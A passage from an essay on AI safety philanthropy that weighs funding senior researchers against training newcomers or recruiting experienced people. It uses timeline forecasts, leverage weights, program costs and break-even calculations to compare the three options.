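The direct-work model assumes that extra work today doesn't affect how much other people do later. The growth model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work attracts more work, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher until AI arrives. The benefit then doesn't depend on the arrival date, so the factor of ten no longer applies. It depends instead on the percentage by which one unit of work raises the total now. The value of work for early arrival relative to late arrival is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

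If early and late arrival are now equally likely, the first factor rises from 0.22 to 1. The direct-work model then gives 15 and the growth model 3, so both favour planning for early arrival. Equal odds are close to Ord's present view, since Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035 and Ord's median is 2038. This is not a reason to avoid training, because a newcomer who starts now and needs five years will be senior at the end of 2031, well inside the early period.

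A donor worried about the next three years has to move the line between early and late arrival. Ord gives a 10–20% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, which makes the first factor 0.11 to 0.25. With the other factors unchanged, the direct-work model gives 1.7 to 3.8 and the growth model 0.33 to 0.75, much as in 2015. The factor of ten still looks reasonable, because a field that grows by 15% a year does 8.4 times as much work in the next twelve years as in the next three. The factor of three has probably shrunk, because much recent research concerns systems like today's, and a smaller factor would favour late arrival further.

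These results are fragile. The direct-work model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every factor and 153 with the highest, and all the estimates came from a few colleagues at one institute. With the gentler diminishing-returns curve that Cook and Corlouer use in their spending model, the factor of ten becomes five and the result of 3.3 falls to about 1.7. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of preparation are of broadly similar value, and that early arrival probably deserved more attention than it was getting.

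A grant to a working researcher resembles the direct-work model, and training comes closer to the growth model. But training increases the number of senior researchers more slowly than the growth model assumes. In the earlier payback example, training two juniors under every senior researcher increased the number of seniors by only about 4% a year. If transformative AI arrives late, the value of training therefore probably lies between the two models' estimates.

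### Three dates for automated AI research

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models assume that avoiding a catastrophe is equally valuable at every date. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill dropped that assumption in Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines and leverage. They compared three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it first, and governments will have done little to prepare. If it arrives in 2035, AI like today's will have had years to spread through the economy, institutions will be more used to it, and China may be in the lead. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States will be about equally likely to lead, and the people working on AI risk will have had nearly two more decades to improve their plans.

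Taylor and MacAskill calculate the leverage of work against AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of a future without takeover. Taylor estimates that such a future would be 29% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54%. Both also rate 2035 well above 2045. They worry that very early arrival would let a handful of people seize power, and that late arrival would give authoritarian governments more influence.

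Suppose our donor thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one. On MacAskill's figures, preparing for 2027 is worthwhile only if it would reduce takeover risk at least 3.1 times as much as preparing for 2035 would. On Taylor's figures, the multiple is 2.6.

According to the note, efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. Direct work has the most leverage near the start of that range, because experienced people can start at once, the risk is higher and fewer others will have time to help. Funding has the most leverage near the end, because funds and organisations can grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. By then, funders may also be able to hire AI researchers about as good as human ones and make as many copies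 of them as they can afford.

Our donor's million is small enough to pay someone who is ready to start, so it can have the leverage of direct work even if transformative AI arrives early. A training grant, like a large fund, needs time to have an effect, so it fits later arrival better.

Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their numbers. They call many inputs guesses, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look most valuable if AI arrived early. Their estimates of how good the future would be in the 2035 scenario differ by a factor of four, even though they worked together. Their more useful point is that plans should count the value of success as well as its probability. They also limit their conclusion to AI takeover. For problems such as preventing coups by people who control AI, they think leverage is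 probably highest if AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

### Projects that need five years or more

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 and argued that people who work on AI risk are probably undervaluing projects that take five or more years to produce results. He thinks governments and the public do far too little to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that specialists have moved from hedging against it to betting on it, although he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

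In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Ord estimates that the risk of finishing too late reduces the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth to a half. He argues that this loss is modest if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as a quick one. He also thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete.

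One of Ord's examples of such projects is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Another is AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was still trying to found when Ord met him about ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these examples after they had succeeded, and many organisations and fields never grow like this. They also had ten years or more to grow, while a similar project that starts today may have to show most of its value in five.

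The world may also change a great deal during a slow project. Nine years before Ord's essay, there were no large language models, and he expects another nine years to bring different technology, different politicians and perhaps different leading companies. With a long timeline, the donor should therefore care more about trainees' research taste than about their familiarity with current methods. A trainee who has learned to choose good problems can apply that skill to whatever replaces today's graders, even if five years spent learning those graders' quirks would be useless in 2035.

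Ord thinks people can divide up the work of preparing for different arrival dates. He compares the problem to that of a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, a job that would take years. Different people can do the two jobs. Similarly, he thinks those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up.

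### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

The strongest reply to Ord is that early arrival would be more dangerous and that fewer people would have time to prepare for it. Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving quantifies this in *Timelines to what?* (2026). He starts from Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. These dates have their own distribution, because some of the decisions may come before transformative AI and some after it. Levin then multiplies each period's share of that distribution by the leverage of work that prepares for it.

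| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin assigns extra leverage to work that prepares for transformative AI arriving before 2029, for two reasons he takes from Greenblatt. First, many more people, including world leaders, will turn to the problem if there is more time. Second, people can aim their work better with less time, because they already know which companies, methods and politicians will probably matter.

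The essay's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that makes a graduate 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Before weighting, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking it scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. After weighting, skipping it wins by 87 to 61. Any leverage above 1.2 before 2029 would have been enough to reverse the first comparison. If the degree doubled the graduate's effectiveness, the leverage would have to be above 3 for skipping it to win.

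The last column of the table below applies the same weights to our donor's trainees. It gives arrival before 2029 a weight of three and arrival after 2036 a weight of one third, and shows the share of the weighted total that comes after the trainee has become senior.

| Lead time | Median wait | Chance of finishing in time | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 79% | 63% |
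| 5 years | 3 years | 31% | 15% |
| 1 year | 12 years | 94% | 80% |
| 5 years | 12 years | 75% | 44% |

With a median forecast of twelve years to transformative AI, weighting for leverage raises the advantage of a recruit who is ready in one year over a newcomer who needs five from 1.26 times to 1.8 times. With a three-year median, the advantage rises from 2.5 times to 4.2 times. A donor who accepts these weights should therefore prefer short lead times much more strongly, even with a fairly late median.

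The weights are weak evidence. Levin adapted them from a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey that asked a slightly different question, and he says they may be totally wrong. He also doubts that the field's current division of effort is far from what the weights imply, and he doesn't advise everyone against master's degrees.

Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of it may come from unusually early arrival. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 10% risk. Each case then contributes eight percentage points to the overall risk, so early arrival accounts for half of it despite being only 20% likely.

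Extra work can help less in a more dangerous situation. On the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model, a small increase in preparedness has an effect proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that things go well. If P is 60% with early arrival and 90% with late arrival, the same increase does 2.7 times as much good in the early case. If P is only 5% with early arrival, it does about half as much good as in the late case. Delaney similarly suggests that people who think catastrophe very likely may do best to prepare for the long timelines in which success is still possible.

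Delaney also argues that it is easier to prepare for early arrival first and change plans later than to do the reverse. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived in 2029, there will be time to reconsider. This applies less to donors, who will have already spent their money, than to researchers, who can redirect their attention. Training and community building also can't be rushed at the end. If a donor's median forecast is twelve years, waiting two years before paying for a newcomer's training loses 11% of the productive years, a tolerable loss in exchange for more information. With a three-year median, the loss is 37%, but few donors with that forecast would want to fund a newcomer who needs five years of training.

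On balance, Delaney finds the reasons to focus on early arrival a bit stronger. He suggests planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance that transformative AI has arrived. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and the median is twelve years, that date is about six years away, and a newcomer who starts now could just be senior by then. If the median is three years, the date is only eighteen months away.

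### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the disagreement is about probability. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Greenblatt, whose forecast Levin relies on, gives fully automated AI research an even chance of arriving by March 2031. These are different events, and automation should come first, but the gap between the forecasts is large enough to change decisions.

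A long project has to be better still if work aimed at early arrival has more leverage. On Ord's figures and with equal leverage, a five-year project has to be only 1.25 times as good as an immediate one to match its value. If work aimed at AI arriving in the next five years has three times the leverage, the project has to be 1.75 times as good. If there is also an even chance that AI arrives within five years, it has to be four times as good.

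Even four times is well below the ten or a hundred times Ord has in mind, so the two sides could agree about an exceptional project and still disagree about an ordinary one. Someone who could found another programme like MATS might reasonably do so even if AI is likely to arrive early. One more place on an existing fellowship is much less likely to be four times as good as a year's funding for a productive researcher, so whether to fund it depends heavily on the donor's forecast and on leverage.

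The case for training also depends on whether the people who join the field later can supervise others. Cotton-Barratt's factor of ten and Levin's factor of three both depend on many more people joining the effort if AI arrives late. If governments and companies take over most of the work, an extra senior researcher in 2036 will add little. But if the newcomers are mostly junior and need direction, as Lawsen expected, that researcher could be worth more than one today.

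Researchers also disagree about whether the field neglects early or late arrival. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided preparing for early arrival because they would look silly if it didn't happen. Ord now suspects that specialists have overcorrected, and Levin thinks the balance may be about right. Delaney suggests analysing how much effort goes towards each timeline, which would test all three views.

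Until somebody does, our donor can ask what each applicant would do without the grant and who else might pay. A million dollars is about 0.05% of this year's funding for AI safety, so the donor doesn't need to divide it between early and late arrival and can spend it all on whichever date has the best unfunded project.

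## The three options compared in numbers

This section compares the donor's three options by how many extra years of senior research a million dollars produces before transformative AI arrives, for median waits of three, seven and fifteen years. The estimates use published costs where they exist and guesses for the rest.

### What fellows, recruits and researchers cost

Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in a request for donations towards MATS's 2026 programmes. That is probably too low now. MATS offered a stipend and computing budget worth up to about $30,000 for the ten weeks of autumn 2026, but for the twelve weeks of winter 2027 it offers up to about $62,000 on its technical tracks, plus housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026). Cheaper programmes include Pivotal Research's nine-week fellowship in London, which offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and £2,000 towards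 housing for people who live elsewhere (Pivotal Research, 2026).

The closest thing to a published price for recruiting experienced people is the cost of Anthropic's fellowship, although it also takes people early in their careers. The stipend in its job advertisement is $3,850 a week for four months, and Anthropic adds about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $127,000 per fellow, excluding the mentors' time. Over 35% of fellows across all past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time, compared with 40% of the first cohort.

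The cost of a year of a researcher's time varies even more. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* describes a small nonprofit's one-year budget of $954,800 for eight staff, or about $119,000 each. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still can't find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

The comparison below uses round numbers. The costs are loosely based on these figures, the lead times are the earlier estimates for a graduate and a security engineer, and the other entries are illustrative.

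| Input | Pay a senior researcher | Train a newcomer | Recruit an experienced person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $400,000 a year | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of becoming senior | Already senior | 20% | 40% |
| Share that would have happened anyway | Half | Half | Half |
| Lead time | None | 5 years | 2 years |
| Output once senior | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The newcomer's $100,000 covers a fellowship and part of an extension. The recruit's $300,000 covers finding the person and roughly a year of retraining. The comparison assumes that from then until they are senior, both produce work worth their pay and their supervisors' time.

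### A worked comparison

A million dollars pays for ten newcomers. Two become senior, but one of them would have done so anyway, so the field gains one senior researcher. If the median wait for transformative AI is seven years, that person has 6.2 productive years. The same million could instead pay for 3.3 recruits, which adds 0.67 of a senior researcher, or 0.6 after allowing for lower output. A recruit with full output would have 8.3 productive years, and 0.6 times 8.3 gives a total of 5.0 productive years.

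The field also has to pay these people once they are senior. At $400,000 per year of full output, the newcomer's 6.2 years cost another $2.5 million. That brings the total to $3.5 million, or 1.8 years of full output per million dollars. The table gives the figures with and without this cost.

| Extra senior years per $1 million | Median 3 years | Median 7 years | Median 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
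| Pay existing researchers | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Train, if others pay later salaries | 1.4 | 6.2 | 17.2 |
| Recruit, if others pay later salaries | 1.6 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| Train, with later salaries included | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Recruit, with later salaries included | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

With later salaries included, paying existing researchers is best if the median wait is three years, and training is best if it is seven or fifteen years. The gap between training and recruiting is always much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. The first row ignores the chance that AI arrives while the donor's money is still paying salaries. Including that chance would lower the row's figure for a three-year median by about a tenth.

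When salaries are included, no option can produce more than 2.5 senior years per $1 million if each year costs $400,000. If every dollar given to existing researchers bought additional research, funding them would reach that limit immediately, while training and recruiting never could. The case for capacity building therefore depends on the field being unable to turn money directly into senior research, or on other funders having plenty of money for salaries later.

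### When training beats recruiting

Let R be the number of senior researchers gained per dollar by training, divided by the number gained per dollar by recruiting, with recruits counted at their actual productivity. Training takes longer, so fewer of its graduates finish before AI arrives. With lead times L_T for training and L_R for recruiting, and a median wait of M years, training wins if

R × 2^(−L_T/M) > 2^(−L_R/M).

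Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

M > (L_T − L_R) / log₂(R).

If training takes three years longer than recruiting but produces twice as many senior researchers per dollar (R = 2), it is the better option when the median wait is longer than three years. An extra delay of one median wait halves the chance of finishing in time, which exactly cancels out the doubled number of researchers. If R is 1.5, the median has to be longer than about five years, and if R is 1.1, longer than about 22. If R is 1 or less, recruiting is better at every median, because training is slower and produces no more researchers per dollar.

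In the worked comparison, R is 1.67 and the break-even median is 4.1 years. Including later salaries doesn't change this, because a year of senior output costs the same whichever way the person arrived. The rule leaves out retirement. Accounting for it would favour training when the median is long and the recruits are old.

The rule is useful mainly because it shows how little the donor needs to know. A donor who is sure that recruiting produces more senior researchers per dollar than training can ignore timelines when choosing between them. If training produces three times as many per dollar, it is the better choice at any median above about 1.9 years. The choice depends on which of the usual forecasts is right only when R is between roughly 1.1 and 2.

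### Which inputs change the ranking

Unfortunately, R could easily fall on either side of that range. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the worked comparison | R | Training wins if the median is longer than |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.67 | 4.1 years |
| 60% of recruits become senior, not 40% | 1.11 | 20 years |
| 10% of newcomers become senior, not 20% | 0.83 | Never |
| Three quarters of the successful newcomers would have succeeded anyway | 0.83 | Never |
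| Three quarters of the successful recruits would have moved anyway | 3.33 | 1.7 years |
| A newcomer costs $60,000 | 2.78 | 2.0 years |
| A recruit costs $127,000 | 0.71 | Never |

Nobody has measured the success rates, and it is even harder to estimate what share of people would have succeeded anyway. Thousands of people apply to fellowships, so many successful fellows would probably have found another way into alignment research. Established physicists with secure jobs are less likely to switch fields without help, but those who accept a first offer may already have been looking for a way to leave.

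*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* gives some evidence of what people in the field think a newcomer is worth. Fifty blog readers with experience in AI alignment compared the value of various goods, including money for a good grantmaker and one extra technical researcher from a programme like MATS. Their answers implied a median value of $125,000 per researcher. A commenter from MATS said that the survey's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times what one more fellow then cost, which implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000. The winter 2027 budget of $62,000 leaves a much smaller margin between cost and estimated value.

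The survey asked about a typical graduate, though, and our donor would be paying for an extra one. Another commenter pointed out that the last person a programme admits should be worse than the median, and that someone has also paid for the months of preparation before a fellowship. The MATS commenter replied that applicants don't form a single ranked list, because each mentor picks by different criteria, and that an extra place sometimes lets MATS take on another mentor. That is a good reason to expect quality to fall only gradually, but it doesn't show that the extra fellow becomes senior because of the place.

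Supervision can also change the ranking. Suppose each newcomer takes an eighth of a senior researcher's time for four years, each recruit takes the same share for two years, and neither produces anything to offset it. With a median of seven years to transformative AI and others paying later salaries, training falls from 6.2 extra senior years to 2.0, while recruiting falls only from 5.0 to 4.2, so recruiting becomes better than training. With a fifteen-year median, training stays ahead, by 12.6 to 11.0. With a three-year median, training uses 1.9 more senior years than it produces.

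### Whether there are enough researchers to fund

Paying existing researchers is the best option only if enough of the money buys research that wouldn't otherwise have happened. With later salaries included, that share must be above 40% for a three-year median, 71% for seven years and 87% for fifteen. In the earlier wage example, most of the money went into higher pay and the share was only about a fifth, so training or recruiting would be better even with a three-year median.

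Beth Barnes, METR's founder, says that METR can raise the money it needs and would like to be many times larger than its present 35 people, but can't find the staff. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A puzzled commenter named five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could each use an extra $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that good groups can still have funding gaps because they want a wider range of funders, the extra spending falls below its funding bar, or its staff haven't had time to look again.

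So even if senior researchers are scarce, some individual researchers may still lack money. A donor who finds a productive group waiting for a large funder to consider it can expect most of a grant to pay for additional work, at least until the large funder considers the group. The same grant would probably add much less work if it went to the salary budget of a group that already can't fill its posts.

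It is also uncertain whether others will pay later salaries. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude had guessed 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. A crash would probably go with slower AI progress, so the field might lose funding for newly trained people's salaries just when those people had the most years left to work.

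### The Center for AI Safety's evaluations

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tried a comparison of this kind, using models described in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models harder to fool.

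The models count an hour of a professor's time as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time as a tenth of a scientist's hour. They credit each programme only for the difference it makes. The table shows research years per million dollars before and after adjusting for changes in productivity over a career, people leaving AI, and the lower value of later research.

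| Programme | Cost | Before time adjustments | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for secondary-school pupils | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Prize competition for professionals | $65,000 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Conference workshop for professionals | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 |

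Before the adjustments, the undergraduate stipends look more than three times as good as the prize competition. Afterwards the competition is slightly ahead, because its participants can start at once.

Much of that change comes from the research discount rate, the percentage of its value that research loses for each year of delay. In the models, this rate is 20% and could plausibly be 30%, mainly because early work counts for more in a growing field.

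A discount of 20% a year has the same effect as a constant yearly chance of transformative AI with a median wait of 3.1 years. The default results therefore already favour quick options about as strongly as the shortest forecasts would, although the discount is mainly due to the growth of the field. Adding the chance that transformative AI arrives, with a median wait of seven years, raises the discount to about 28% a year.

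The student group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones, because some of its members are already doctoral students. The order of the professional programmes doesn't change with the rate, since they all influence research that starts immediately. A higher rate favours professional programmes over student ones, just as a shorter median AI timeline favours recruiting over training.

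The models also include direct funding. Paying a talented scientist $500,000 for a year scores 170 research years per million dollars, and supporting a doctoral student for five years at a total of $250,000 scores 35. The scientist's year counts as 84 research years because the model assumes ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant. A $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference supposedly produces 150 research years, nearly twice as many as the scientist, by very slightly shifting the interests of many established researchers.

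That result is hard to believe, and it depends entirely on a shift that nobody measured. According to the evaluations, their inputs are first-pass guesses, and reasonable disagreement about which topics are relevant can change the results a thousandfold. The evaluations also count programmes' budgets as costs, but not the later salaries of the people they influence. That is fair for professors whose universities will pay them anyway, but it understates the cost of programmes for students who will need jobs at alignment organisations.

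### Why a mix can beat the best single option

The social event scores so well partly because it is tiny. The evaluation of professional programmes predicts that it would scale much less well than the workshop, and concludes that a funder with a large budget should probably run several programmes at once. The same reasoning applies to our three options, because a field's first fellowship takes the best applicants and mentors, and later ones get those who are left.

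Suppose that quadrupling the spending on any option only doubles what it produces, and that spending the whole budget on one option produces the amounts in the worked comparison, with later salaries included. With a seven-year median, training alone produces 1.8 senior years. Splitting the same budget 42% to training, 37% to recruiting and 21% to existing researchers produces 2.7, about 50% more, because the first dollars spent on each option produce the most. With a three-year median, the best split is 47% to existing researchers, 29% to recruiting and 23% to training.

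The options also help one another, so the case for a mix is stronger than this sum suggests. Coefficient Giving funds both research and efforts to bring in new researchers. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invites theorists, experimental researchers and engineers to apply for jobs, and expects to need more people or computing later. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into AI safety, has raised $50 million from the same funder for two years of work. Without new researchers, grants like Resolution's would mostly move people between employers, and Kairos's recruits will need the jobs that such grants fund.

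Our donor's million is too small for diminishing returns to be much of a reason to split it, and uncertainty about timelines isn't by itself a reason either. If a three-year and a fifteen-year median seem equally likely, training produces an average of 9.3 extra years and recruiting 6.7, provided others pay later salaries. An even split produces 8.0, which is less than training alone, though giving more weight to early arrival would narrow the gap.
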